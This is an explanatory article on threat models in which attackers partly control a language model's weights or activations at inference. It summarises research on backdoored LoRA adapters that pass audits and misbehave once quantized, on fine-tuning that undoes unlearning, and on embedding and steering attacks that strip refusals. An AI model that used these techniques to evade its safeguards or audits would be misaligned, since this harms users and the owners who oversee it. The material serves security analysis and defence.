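# Threat models in which an attacker partly controls a model's weights at inference

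## What is partial control over a model's weights?

A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of stored numbers. Training determines these numbers, and the owner usually leaves them fixed afterwards when running the model on new text, a stage called inference. Someone has partial control over the weights if they can change the numbers the model computes with at inference, but only in restricted ways, such as attaching a small file of extra weights or flipping a few bits in memory.

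Partial control lies between the two kinds of access that most security research on language models assumes, in which the attacker either can only type prompts or has a complete copy of the weights and can do anything to it. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its owner's rules) as assuming that the attacker can change only the input, whether or not they can see inside the model. That assumption does not fit a service that loads adapters from strangers or learns from its users' documents.

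### One layer of a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and most of its weights sit in one repeated operation:

y = Wx + b

Here x is a list of numbers that encodes the text at that point, W is a table of weights, b is another list of weights, and y is the result, which the model passes to the next step. Engineers call x and y activations. The model computes new activations for every text it reads, but its weights stay the same.

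*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to compare three ways of changing a model's behaviour. Retraining a layer alters W and b directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type of adapter, keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength m, to the activations, which has the same effect as changing b.

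The three differ greatly in size. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the main activation vectors have 4,096 entries, according to *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026). For a square layer of that width, and an adapter whose matrices are 16 entries wide on their narrow side, Xu and colleagues' formulas give these counts:

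| Change | The layer afterwards | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the layer | (W + ΔW)x + (b + Δb) | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA adapter of rank 16 | (W + BA)x + b | 131,072 |
| Steering vector | Wx + (b + mv) | 4,096 |

The adapter and the steering vector differ in more than size. The adapter's contribution, BAx, depends on the input x, while the steering vector adds the same mv for every text. An adapter can therefore act strongly on some texts and hardly at all on others.

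### Effective weights

The effective weights are the parameters the model uses to produce an answer. They consist of the base weights plus any adapter, edit or update, and may differ from those in the file that the owner published or tested.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving quantization, which means rounding weights to a coarser grid to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values; if the grid has steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. An owner may audit an adapter on the unrounded model, W + ΔW, and then serve it on the rounded one, Q(W) + ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's contribution and Q is the rounding. Without changing W or Q, Li and colleagues built adapters that gave correct decisions in the audited model and the attacker's chosen decisions in the served one.

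An update can also change the served weights without changing the released file. Every value between two rounding boundaries rounds to the same stored code, so a weight can move within that interval and still round to its original code. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) trained updates of this kind on published 4-bit releases of Qwen3 and Gemma. The models learned 83–99% of a set of new facts, and every constrained weight still rounded to its released code. The purpose is benign (an owner can update a certified model without issuing a new one), and the paper states that the updated model is a different function from the released one. The update is in a separate file, so an owner who verifies only the released file has not verified the update.

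The definition needs a limit on the other side, because in one exact sense every prompt changes the weights. Suppose the vector a enters a layer when the model reads a question alone, and a + δ enters when some earlier text precedes the question. The layer computes W(a + δ). It would give the same result without the earlier text if its weights were W + M, with

M = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

since Ma = Wδ. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove this for the weights that follow a model's attention step, the step that brings in information from earlier text. They stress that no hardware ever carries out the update; it is only mathematically equivalent to what the model does. If such implicit updates counted, every prompt would be an attack on the weights and the term would separate nothing. "Effective weights" therefore covers only changes that the system actually makes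 to its parameters. A steering vector is a real addition to the activations, so the power to set one counts as partial control, whether one describes it as a change to y or to b.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" for any change to weights or activations, up to retraining every parameter. An attacker has partial control when something limits which of these changes they can make. Often the limit is on the form of the change, which might have to be a low-rank matrix, one vector or a few bits. In other cases the attacker can choose only the text or ratings from which the system computes its own update, and has to predict what that update will be.

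### Threat models

How much such a restriction protects anyone depends on who is attacking and why. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model and judge defences against it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They add that the capabilities must be constrained, because an unconstrained attacker can trivially bypass any defence. One example they give of what such an attacker could do is flip bits in a network's weights, which they consider outside the scope of defences against manipulated inputs. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

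*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers' goals into three kinds. An attacker can make a system useless (availability), make it give particular wrong outputs while it otherwise works normally (integrity), or extract secrets such as training data (confidentiality). Partial control over weights mostly threatens integrity. An attacker's knowledge covers the model, its data and the defence. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it is called adaptive, and Carlini and colleagues see little value in tests against any other kind. Grosse and colleagues define capabilities as what the attacker can alter.

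Li and colleagues, for example, give a complete threat model for their adapter attack. The attacker wants to publish a useful adapter that passes an audit and later changes decisions about one chosen class of inputs. The attacker knows the public base model and the common quantization methods, but not which method the victim uses. The attacker can train the adapter freely, but cannot modify the base model, the quantization method, the serving software or users' inputs, and has no access to the deployed system.

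The meaning of an attack success rate depends on these details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, and the warning applies here too. A 90% success rate for someone who trained the victim's adapter is a very different finding from 90% for someone who wrote one web page that the victim's system happened to read. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that academic threat models often assume more access than outsiders get in practice. The survey did not seek out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about adapters or live updates.

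### Reading and writing

Researchers commonly sort attacks into white-box and black-box. These terms describe what an attacker knows, but don't indicate whether the attacker can change anything. For Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and a black-box attacker has none, beyond perhaps the answers to some queries. *Spartan Networks* (2018) states explicitly that its white-box attacker has "read-only" access to the parameters, through a badly protected file.

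Later usage blurred the distinction between reading a model and changing it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define white-box access as the unrestricted ability to "observe" a system's workings, but they also include the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "white-box parameter access" to mean the ability to both read and modify weights. The ambiguity does little harm for auditors, who can fine-tune a private copy that no customer uses. But an attacker who wants to affect other people has to change the model they are using, and being able to read that model is not enough.

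An attacker can have read access to a model's weights without write access, or the reverse. Anyone can download and study an open-weight model, but this doesn't let them change the copy that a company runs on its own servers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that read access still helps attackers prepare an attack, even if they cannot modify anything. Conversely, if a system turns someone's document into a weight update, that person has changed the weights without seeing them. Attackers often have some kinds of access but not others. The attacker in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can read and rewrite the whole weight file, perhaps through a hijacked publishing account, but cannot observe the victim's queries or the model's outputs once it is running.

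Defenders have a similar problem. A company that downloads an adapter can read all of its weights but cannot verify who trained it, how, or on what data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes the adapter as a black box to that company.

### Two meanings of "at inference"

An attacker can change a model's effective weights while the model is serving requests. Test-time training, the subject of Antonelli and colleagues' paper, is the clearest case. The system receives a request, takes a few small training steps on data that came with it, answers with the adjusted weights, and then resets them. The weights θ become θ′ = T(θ, D; λ), where D is the data, T is the update procedure and λ is its settings. The attacker needs access to the live service and supplies part of D.

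An attacker can also prepare the change in advance, so that it takes effect when the victim attaches a component. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the supplier of an adapter finishes all the work before the victim downloads anything. Once attached, the adapter changes the effective weights used for every answer, but its harmful decisions appear only when the base model's weights have been rounded.

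An adapter and a session update both count as control at inference, because the model uses the attacker's weights when it produces its answer. A company can inspect an adapter before deployment, though Li and colleagues' attack succeeds because the company inspects it under the wrong conditions. No earlier audit can examine a session update, because the update does not exist until the session starts. Training on user feedback falls somewhere between, because the data arrive from the live service but the company usually has some time to look at an update before putting it into use.

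### Who the attackers are

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, distinguish "live data poisoning", which happens through feedback or content that a system takes in, from "live model poisoning", which happens through the update mechanism, the running software or the storage for the model files. The distinction is useful because it separates people who supply data from people who tamper with the model itself.

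An ordinary user supplies data in the form of prompts, uploaded documents and ratings. Someone who writes content that the system retrieves, such as a web page, also supplies data, but may have no account with the service and no way to see its answers. An adapter supplier provides weights, though only in an add-on. A tenant is another customer of the cloud provider whose programs run on the same hardware as the model. If the isolation between them is poor, the tenant may be able to disturb the memory that holds the model. An insider works for the company or one of its contractors and may have direct write access to the model's files. A thief with an engineer's password has much the same powers as the engineer. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists insiders, compromised suppliers, stolen credentials, weak isolation and tampered packaging as routes to altering a model.

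A user who removes a model's safeguards for their own use poses a different problem from an attacker who harms other users. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) classes both as model modification, which covers overwriting weights to plant hidden behaviour and fine-tuning a model to remove its guardrails. NIST slides on attacks against machine learning refer to restrictions that an owner places on a system's use to prevent harm to others. A user who gets past such restrictions may well hurt someone, but the service still works as intended for every other customer.

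Changes to a model's weights can be distinguished by their scope and persistence. Scope is who is affected, whether only the attacker's own session, one customer, or everyone. Persistence is how long the change lasts, whether for one answer, for one session, or until someone reverses it. The attacks that Antonelli and colleagues test have the narrowest scope, since a user obtains forbidden answers to their own question and the provider then resets the model. The user gains rather little if the model is open-weight, because they could download it and remove the safeguards themselves, but with a closed model the attack gives them something they could not otherwise have. In either case, changing what other customers receive requires influence over the provider's running copy.

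### A running example

A fictional company serves an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model as an assistant for office work. It rounds the base weights to 4 bits and runs the model on a rented server that other tenants share. A few engineers can write to the store that holds the model files. The service has four features that alter the effective weights or the activations:

| Feature | How it works | Persistence | Scope |
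|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party adapter | The company downloaded a LoRA adapter for document review from a public hub | Until the company removes it | All customers |
| Steering feature | Customers set the strength of stored vectors, for example for a more formal tone | While the setting is on | The customer who sets it |
| Session updates | The system makes small weight updates from documents that a user uploads or that it retrieves from the web | Until the session ends | That session |
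| Thumbs-up feedback | Every week the company trains a second, in-house adapter to produce answers of the kind that users rated well | Until the company reverses it | All customers |

At a layer where all four apply, the model computes

y = (Q(W) + ΔW_adapter + ΔW_feedback + ΔW_session)x + b + mv

and only Q(W), the rounded form of W, and b come from the file that the original developer released.

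## How do attacker capabilities range from inputs to full weight access?

Outsiders can influence four terms of the layer's equation through the four features of the running example, and a tenant who disturbs the server's memory may alter a fifth, Q(W). These attackers fall between two more familiar ones, a user who only types prompts and an insider who can replace every file.

Six properties describe each capability: what the attacker can write, how much of it, when, how long the change lasts, whom it affects, and what feedback the attacker gets. The table gives typical answers for all except how much the attacker can write. The rows on input embeddings and fine-tuning assume features that the company doesn't yet offer.

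| Capability | What the attacker writes | When | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text input | The words of a prompt | At each request | One conversation | The attacker's own session | The answers |
| Input embeddings | Vectors in place of words | At each request | One conversation | The attacker's own session | The answers |
| Activations | A steering vector, or only its strength | At each request | While the setting is on | One customer | The answers |
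| Bit flips | A few bits of the stored weights | While the model is in memory | Until the company reloads the weights | All customers | Answers, if the tenant is also a customer |
| Adapter | Low-rank matrices | Before deployment | Until the company removes it | All customers | None after delivery |
| Data-triggered update | Text from which the system computes an update | During a session | Until the session ends | That session | Answers for the user, nothing for the author of a web page |
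| Rewards | Ratings of answers | Before each weekly update | Until the company reverses it | All customers | The updated model's answers |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples that can change every weight | Before the tuned model goes into use | Until someone replaces the model | Whoever uses the tuned copy | The tuned model's answers |
| Full replacement | Every weight | Before the server loads the files | Until the company restores them | All customers | Often none |

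How much an attacker controls is easy to count when the attacker supplies the numbers directly, but harder when the attacker supplies ratings, because the system computes the update. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a bound in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*: if a system samples k answers to a prompt and scores each as right or wrong, the scores carry at most k bits of information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore carries at most one bit, although the resulting update may change many weights.

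*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Persistence here means the attacker's own effort, which may be a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions. When an attacker changes weights, how long the change lasts matters more, since someone who acts once can leave a change that lasts for months. None of the four properties covers the size or form of the change.

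A change to a model's weights can also remain after much of its effect on behaviour has faded. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%, then rose to 61% after ordinary further training on example answers. Yet across all the paper's runs, later training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average. The training had largely compensated for the edit instead of removing it. A company that sees normal behaviour return therefore can't conclude that its weights are back to normal.

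*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of adapting a model partly by how easy they are to reverse. It rates fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights unchanged as easy. That ranking makes sense for an engineer adjusting a model gradually, but reversing an attack depends more on whether the company notices it and has kept a clean copy of the model. If so, the company can undo even a full replacement by reloading that copy.

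### Input embeddings

The smallest step beyond typing a prompt is controlling the vectors that represent it. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one in a table, and passes these vectors, called embeddings, to its first layer. An attacker who types text can only choose vectors from the table, while one who controls the embeddings can submit any vectors, including ones that match no token.

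In a model 4,096 numbers wide, an attacker who controls twenty embedding vectors can set 81,920 numbers. These numbers vary continuously, so an attacker who can also read the weights can calculate how a slight change to each one would affect the answer and improve all of them together. An attacker limited to text can only replace one token with another, though the number of options is still huge. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

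*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that leaves the weights alone and adds a few optimised vectors to each harmful request. The models were open-weight and included Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. With vectors optimised separately for each request, at least one reply avoided refusal for 100% of requests on every model except Vicuna, where the lowest figure was 99.4%. This measure of success is generous because the test looked for stock refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply could pass, and a request counted if any of many attempts succeeded. In one comparison, counting a single reply per request lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5%.

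One set of vectors could also work for many requests, including ones that Schwinn and colleagues had not used to build it. This took less computing than fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safeguards and succeeded at least as often. The vectors also recovered facts that developers had trained models to forget more often than direct questions did. An attacker can therefore get some of the results of retraining without write access to any weight, but only in sessions where they control the input.

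Whether anyone can send embeddings directly to a hosted model depends on the serving software. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, in the documentation for the major open-source serving program vLLM, explains how an operator can let requests include embeddings. It advises enabling this only for trusted users, because embeddings with the wrong shape may crash the program. It doesn't mention safeguards. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option in a commercial product.

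Activations deeper in the model are usually harder to reach. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that standard vLLM restricts access to a deployed model's internal states, which prevents both steering and some ways of detecting adversarial prompts. Their plug-in opens those states for both purposes. An operator who installs it to catch attacks therefore has to control who else can use it.

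### Where steering and weight edits coincide

As noted earlier, steering has the same effect as a change to a layer's bias:

(Wx + b) + mv = Wx + (b + mv)

The two sides are equal for every x, so no test of the model's answers could tell which of the two someone had done.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) put this into practice with vectors meant to make a model more truthful. The method steers selected attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention step. Since each head's vector is constant, their combined effect at a layer is one constant vector, which the paper writes into the bias:

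bias = α Σ Q_h σ_h θ_h

Here θ_h is the steering direction for head h, σ_h is the spread of activations along it, Q_h is the matrix that carries the head's output back to the main activations, and α is the overall steering strength. The paper links to an edited Llama 2 model with the steering built in, so anyone who runs it gets the steered behaviour without any steering code.

The equivalence holds only if the layer has a bias to edit. Glass and colleagues note that weights cannot absorb a constant offset. This is true of the matrix W alone, because a matrix maps a zero input to zero, whereas steering adds mv even then. If a layer has no bias, someone has to add one, which changes the model's structure as well as its parameter values.

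Some other kinds of steering fit into the matrix itself. Suppose d is a direction of length one in the activations and an attacker wants to remove whatever part of a layer's output lies along it. At run time, the system would replace the output h with h − d(dᵀh). If h = Wz, the same result comes from replacing W with

W′ = W − ddᵀW

Glass and colleagues used this edit in their refusal experiment. The change, −ddᵀW, has rank one, so a very small adapter could hold it. *WAQS* (2026) extends the idea to a type of steering that varies with the input. It shows that such steering can still be folded exactly into the weights if the steered output is a matrix times the activations plus a constant.

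Translation in the other direction, from weight updates to steering vectors, is usually only approximate, because an adapter's contribution depends on the input. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) perform this conversion in *First-Order Steering* and derive limits on the error. Even when two changes are equivalent, an attacker may find one more easily than the other. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) proves that training a steering vector and training a bias inside the same block generally push the numbers in different directions, so the two searches explore different changes.

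A threat model that treats "activation attacks" and "weight attacks" as separate categories will count some changes twice. The practical difference is where the change is stored. If mv is in one customer's settings, it affects that customer until they turn it off. An attacker who adds mv to b in the shared model file affects every customer, and a check of customers' settings won't find the change.

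### How many numbers the attacker chooses

In the 4,096-wide layer counted earlier, the matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter has 0.78% as many numbers, and a steering vector has 0.024% as many. If the company stores each weight in 4 bits, the layer takes up 67,108,864 bits, and an attacker who flips one of them changes a single weight.

These percentages count the numbers an attacker chooses, not the weights that change. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W normally alters every entry of W. The low rank restricts the pattern of the change, because each column of BA has to be a linear combination of the 16 columns of B, but it doesn't restrict the size. An attacker who doubles B doubles the adapter's contribution, just as doubling m doubles the effect of steering on the layer's output.

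Benign training provides some of the clearest evidence that a few numbers can have a large effect. *LoRA* (2021) reduced the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 while matching or beating full fine-tuning on quality. TinyLoRA, a method from Morris and colleagues, passes a handful of trained numbers through fixed random matrices, so that each number controls a pattern of changes spread across a weight matrix. Training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised the score of a 7.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems.

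The 15-point gain probably overstates the effect on the model's ability. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88% on that test, under a different evaluation procedure. The results across six mathematics tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2%.

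In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one steering vector per layer and froze everything else. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose from 66% to 87%, the same gain as training every weight. Over 16 comparisons on four models, steering ranged from about seven points worse than full training to eight points better.

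Sinii and colleagues think the vectors mostly amplify skills the model already has. If so, an attacker who controls only a few numbers could more easily switch an existing behaviour on or off, such as refusing requests, than teach the model something new. Morris and colleagues' results fit this. Tiny updates worked well with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model already produces some of the time, but training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Neither paper tested attacks, so the inference about attackers is indirect.

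A defender who limits an attacker to a small share of the parameters has shown very little about the model's safety. A limit on a steering vector's strength, or on which vectors a customer can select, rules out specific changes, and the defender can test the ones that remain.

### Why the capabilities form a partial order

It is tempting to read the capabilities as a ladder from text input up to full replacement, with each rung stronger than the one below. But attacker B is at least as strong as attacker A only if B can make every change that A can. If C(A) is the set of changes open to A, including when each happens and whom it affects, the condition is

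C(A) ⊆ C(B)

Mathematicians call a relation of this kind a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

Some attackers can do everything another type of attacker can. An attacker who knows the embedding lookup table and can submit any embeddings can submit the embeddings of any text, and so can do everything a text attacker can in the same session. Similarly, an attacker who can set any rank-16 adapter can also set any rank-8 adapter at the same layers, for the same users.

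Suppose the company lets a user load an adapter into their own session, and a tenant on the same server can flip one bit of a stored weight. The adapter can change all 16,777,216 effective weights of a layer in an enormous number of patterns, but only in that user's session. The bit flip changes one weight, and the tenant may have little control over which one, but it affects every customer. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so neither is stronger.

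When the tenant flips one bit, the entry in row i and column j of the matrix changes by some amount c, so the i-th output changes by c times the j-th input. This change has rank one because it affects a single entry. If the user's adapter applies to that layer, it can reproduce the change in the user's own session, along with many changes the tenant can't make, but it can't reproduce the effect on other people. Ranking attackers only by the form of the change would therefore put the user far above the tenant and miss the attack that affects more people.

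Two attackers can also be impossible to rank within a single session, because each can do something the other can't. An attacker who controls the prompt's embeddings can give every prompt position a different vector, but can't directly control the activations while the model writes its answer. An attacker with a steering vector can keep adding it throughout the answer, but has to add the same vector at each position.

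The order ranks attackers by what they can change, which is different from what they can achieve. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay, 2019) defines both relations for hardware circuits. An attacker is less capable than another if it controls only some of the components the other controls, and less powerful if it can break only some of the security requirements the other can break. In the paper's example, which has three components and three requirements, an attacker who controls one particular gate can break all three requirements, as can an attacker who controls every component. An attacker who controls a different gate can break only one requirement, which the circuit already fails without any attack.

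Language models seem to behave similarly. Full fine-tuning can change a model far more than a steering vector can, but a steering vector is enough for some goals. Rothstein-Morris and colleagues suggest that designers may want to prioritize attackers who control little but can break as much as those who control more.

The order also determines which security results carry over from one attacker to another. *Trust a Few* (2026), on the security of communication protocols, notes that if a claim holds against one attacker, it holds against every less capable one. Likewise, if one attacker can succeed, so can every more capable one. Neither inference works for attackers that cannot be ranked against each other. For example, showing that a service is safe against hostile session adapters does not show that it is safe against flipped bits, or vice versa. Similar gaps exist in privacy research.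 *SoK* (2022) compares formal models of attacks that infer training data and proves that, for several pairs, no general method turns a guarantee about one into a guarantee about the other.

Attackers also differ in the feedback they get. The attacker in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* can rewrite the whole model but sees nothing once it is running, so they have to get the change right in advance. An ordinary user sees each answer and can try again, but can change almost nothing. Showing that one attacker is stronger in every respect therefore requires comparing what they can see as well as what they can change.

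### Tampering and prompting on the same models

Researchers usually test different attacker capabilities on different models, which makes the results hard to compare. Che and colleagues ran input attacks and tampering attacks on the same 65 models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to train the model to lose its knowledge of biology with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions from each method's training run and added one published model.

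Five of the attacks searched for or wrote prompts. The other six changed the model's embeddings, its activations at one layer, or its weights, either through pruning (setting the least important weights to zero) or through one of three kinds of fine-tuning. Each attack had to work across many questions, so that it couldn't succeed just by forcing one answer. The measure was accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test.

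The original model's accuracy was 70%. The most successful version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best input attack on each raised accuracy only to between 27% and 39%, while the best tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. Accuracy stayed at 36% for the eighth method, which was designed to resist tampering but left the model barely able to write fluently.

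Che and colleagues then compared the best input attack on each model with the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks, one that trained an adapter and one that trained every weight. The fine-tuning attack did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute also supplied private input attacks that most of the research team could not see. The stronger fine-tuning attack did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 models.

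The exceptions are consistent with the partial order, which covers everything an attacker could do. The experiment measured only particular attacks with short training runs, and a longer or better-chosen run might have done more.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, although an appendix lists runs of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught the model the missing material, so most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights.

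Success rates for the eleven attacks tended to rise and fall together. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few underlying scores, and found that three components explained 89% of the variation across models. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. But the sample may explain part of the pattern, because all 65 models descend from one model and most come in groups of eight from the same training run.

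A developer could use these results to test a closed model, whose users can only send text. Testers can't try every prompt, so the worst answer they find shows only that the model can do at least that badly. The developer can also fine-tune a private copy and measure how much that recovers. Che and colleagues compare this to building a structure to withstand more than its expected load. If even fine-tuning recovers little, the developer has some reason to expect that prompts discovered later won't recover much either. This is only a tendency, because the institute's attacks did better than fine-tuning on five models.

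A bad result is harder to interpret. For the unlearning method with the best overall score, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 66%, while the best input attack reached 28%. A developer who took 66% as the danger from prompts would have greatly overestimated the known input attacks. Tampering results can still help predict the worst input attack on a model. When Che and colleagues predicted it from the results of four other attacks, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks. Tampering attacks did not help them predict the average input attack.

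It is uncertain how far this extends to other models, because every model in the study derives from Llama-3-8B, which is small and old by current standards. The tampering results were also weak predictors of performance on a different biology test from the UK institute. In a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on eight of nine models, and the exception was a model that its developer had trained to comply with everything. Nine models were too few to show whether tampering results predict which models are easiest to jailbreak.

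## What can an attacker do through steering vectors and activations?

People usually build steering vectors to change a model's tone, format or personality. A vector can also stop the model from refusing harmful requests, even when no one intends it to.

### How steering works

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect. To make a vector for formal writing, an engineer might take twenty requests and add "write formally" to a copy of each. The engineer runs all forty texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences:

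v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ is a request with the instruction, xᵢ⁻ is the same request without it, h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer (often at the last token), and N is the number of pairs. What the two texts in a pair share tends to cancel, leaving the effect of the instruction. To use the vector, the serving software replaces h with h + mv at that layer. A positive strength m makes the writing more formal, and a negative m makes it less formal.

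As described earlier, some weight edits are equivalent to steering. For example, *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that an edit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to a small Qwen model amounts to steering in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activations.

The recipe doesn't guarantee that v affects only formality. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a vector can work on some inputs and weaken or reverse on others. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task when used alone but toward an unrelated task when added together. A company that has tested its formal-tone vector at one strength therefore can't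 assume much about how it will behave at other strengths or when customers combine it with a second vector.

An attacker who can read a model's weights can copy steering vectors directly from the weights instead of deriving them from contrasting texts. Each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that these vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do.

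### Who can set a vector

The operator of a model has the most direct control. Debian publishes a manual for the server in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models. The manual lists start-up options that load a vector from a file and set its strength and the layers it applies to. Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* describes DwarfStar 4, a stripped-down version of llama.cpp that runs a single model and has steering built in.

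Some software also lets whoever sends a request control the steering. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in where the operator stores the vector, strength and layers in a configuration file, but individual requests can override them. PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* lets a client send a steering vector in the request. Since vLLM processes several people's requests together, the plug-in must track which part of the shared computation each vector applies to. An error in this tracking could let one user's vector change another user's session.

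Commercial access to steering has narrowed. The interpretability company Goodfire offered steering through an API but deprecated it in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

The publisher of a shared vector chooses every number in it but may have no access to the service that uses it, and someone else decides when to switch it on. A page on Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, offers ready-made vectors for storytelling style and outlook, along with the commands to load them. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework built on vLLM, can fetch such vectors from an outside service.

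In the running example, the company chooses v and customers choose only m. A malicious customer can therefore exploit only what the stored vectors already do, but this limit is a weaker protection than it sounds.

### Harmless vectors can weaken refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects refusals in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2, Gemma and four sizes of Qwen2.5. Their vectors were for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy, and none was designed to affect refusal. They gave the steered models harmful requests from a standard benchmark, both as written and with two simple prompt attacks, and used another language model to judge the replies.

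In the paper's main example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering. The self-awareness vector alone raised this to 42%, and adding simple prompt attacks raised it to 80%. The 42% is an extreme case. Without attack prompts, steering usually changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for this model across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. Steering had much larger effects when combined with attack prompts, with some traits often raising ASR by more than 30 points.

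Across all models and attacks, the largest increase in ASR was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised ASR, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems unexpectedly lowered it.

These results are a problem for anyone who screens vectors by their labels. Before releasing its API, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or explicit content and malicious behaviour, according to its *Our approach to safety*. A self-awareness vector would probably have passed that filter. Goodfire also filtered inputs and outputs, which might have caught some of the resulting answers.

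### Why it happens

Li and colleagues' explanation relies on an earlier finding that one direction in the activations has a large influence on whether a model refuses. They estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Adding r makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. A vector for some other trait may happen to point partly along r or against it. The cosine measures this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1:

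cos(v, r) = vᵀr / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

The vectors that raised the attack success rate tended to have negative cosines. Under one of the prompt attacks, the cosine accounted for 85–91% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the attack success rate in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along r before steering, much as Glass and colleagues did with a layer's weights. This shrank the average change in ASR by only 11–25%, depending on the model. If the overlap were the whole cause, ASR would have stayed roughly where it was without steering. The component along r therefore causes some of the damage, but most of it comes from elsewhere.

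Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component they removed. Either could explain why the cosine predicts the damage so well while removing the overlap repairs so little of it. A company could use the cosine to decide which vectors to test first, but a vector may still be unsafe when its cosine is zero.

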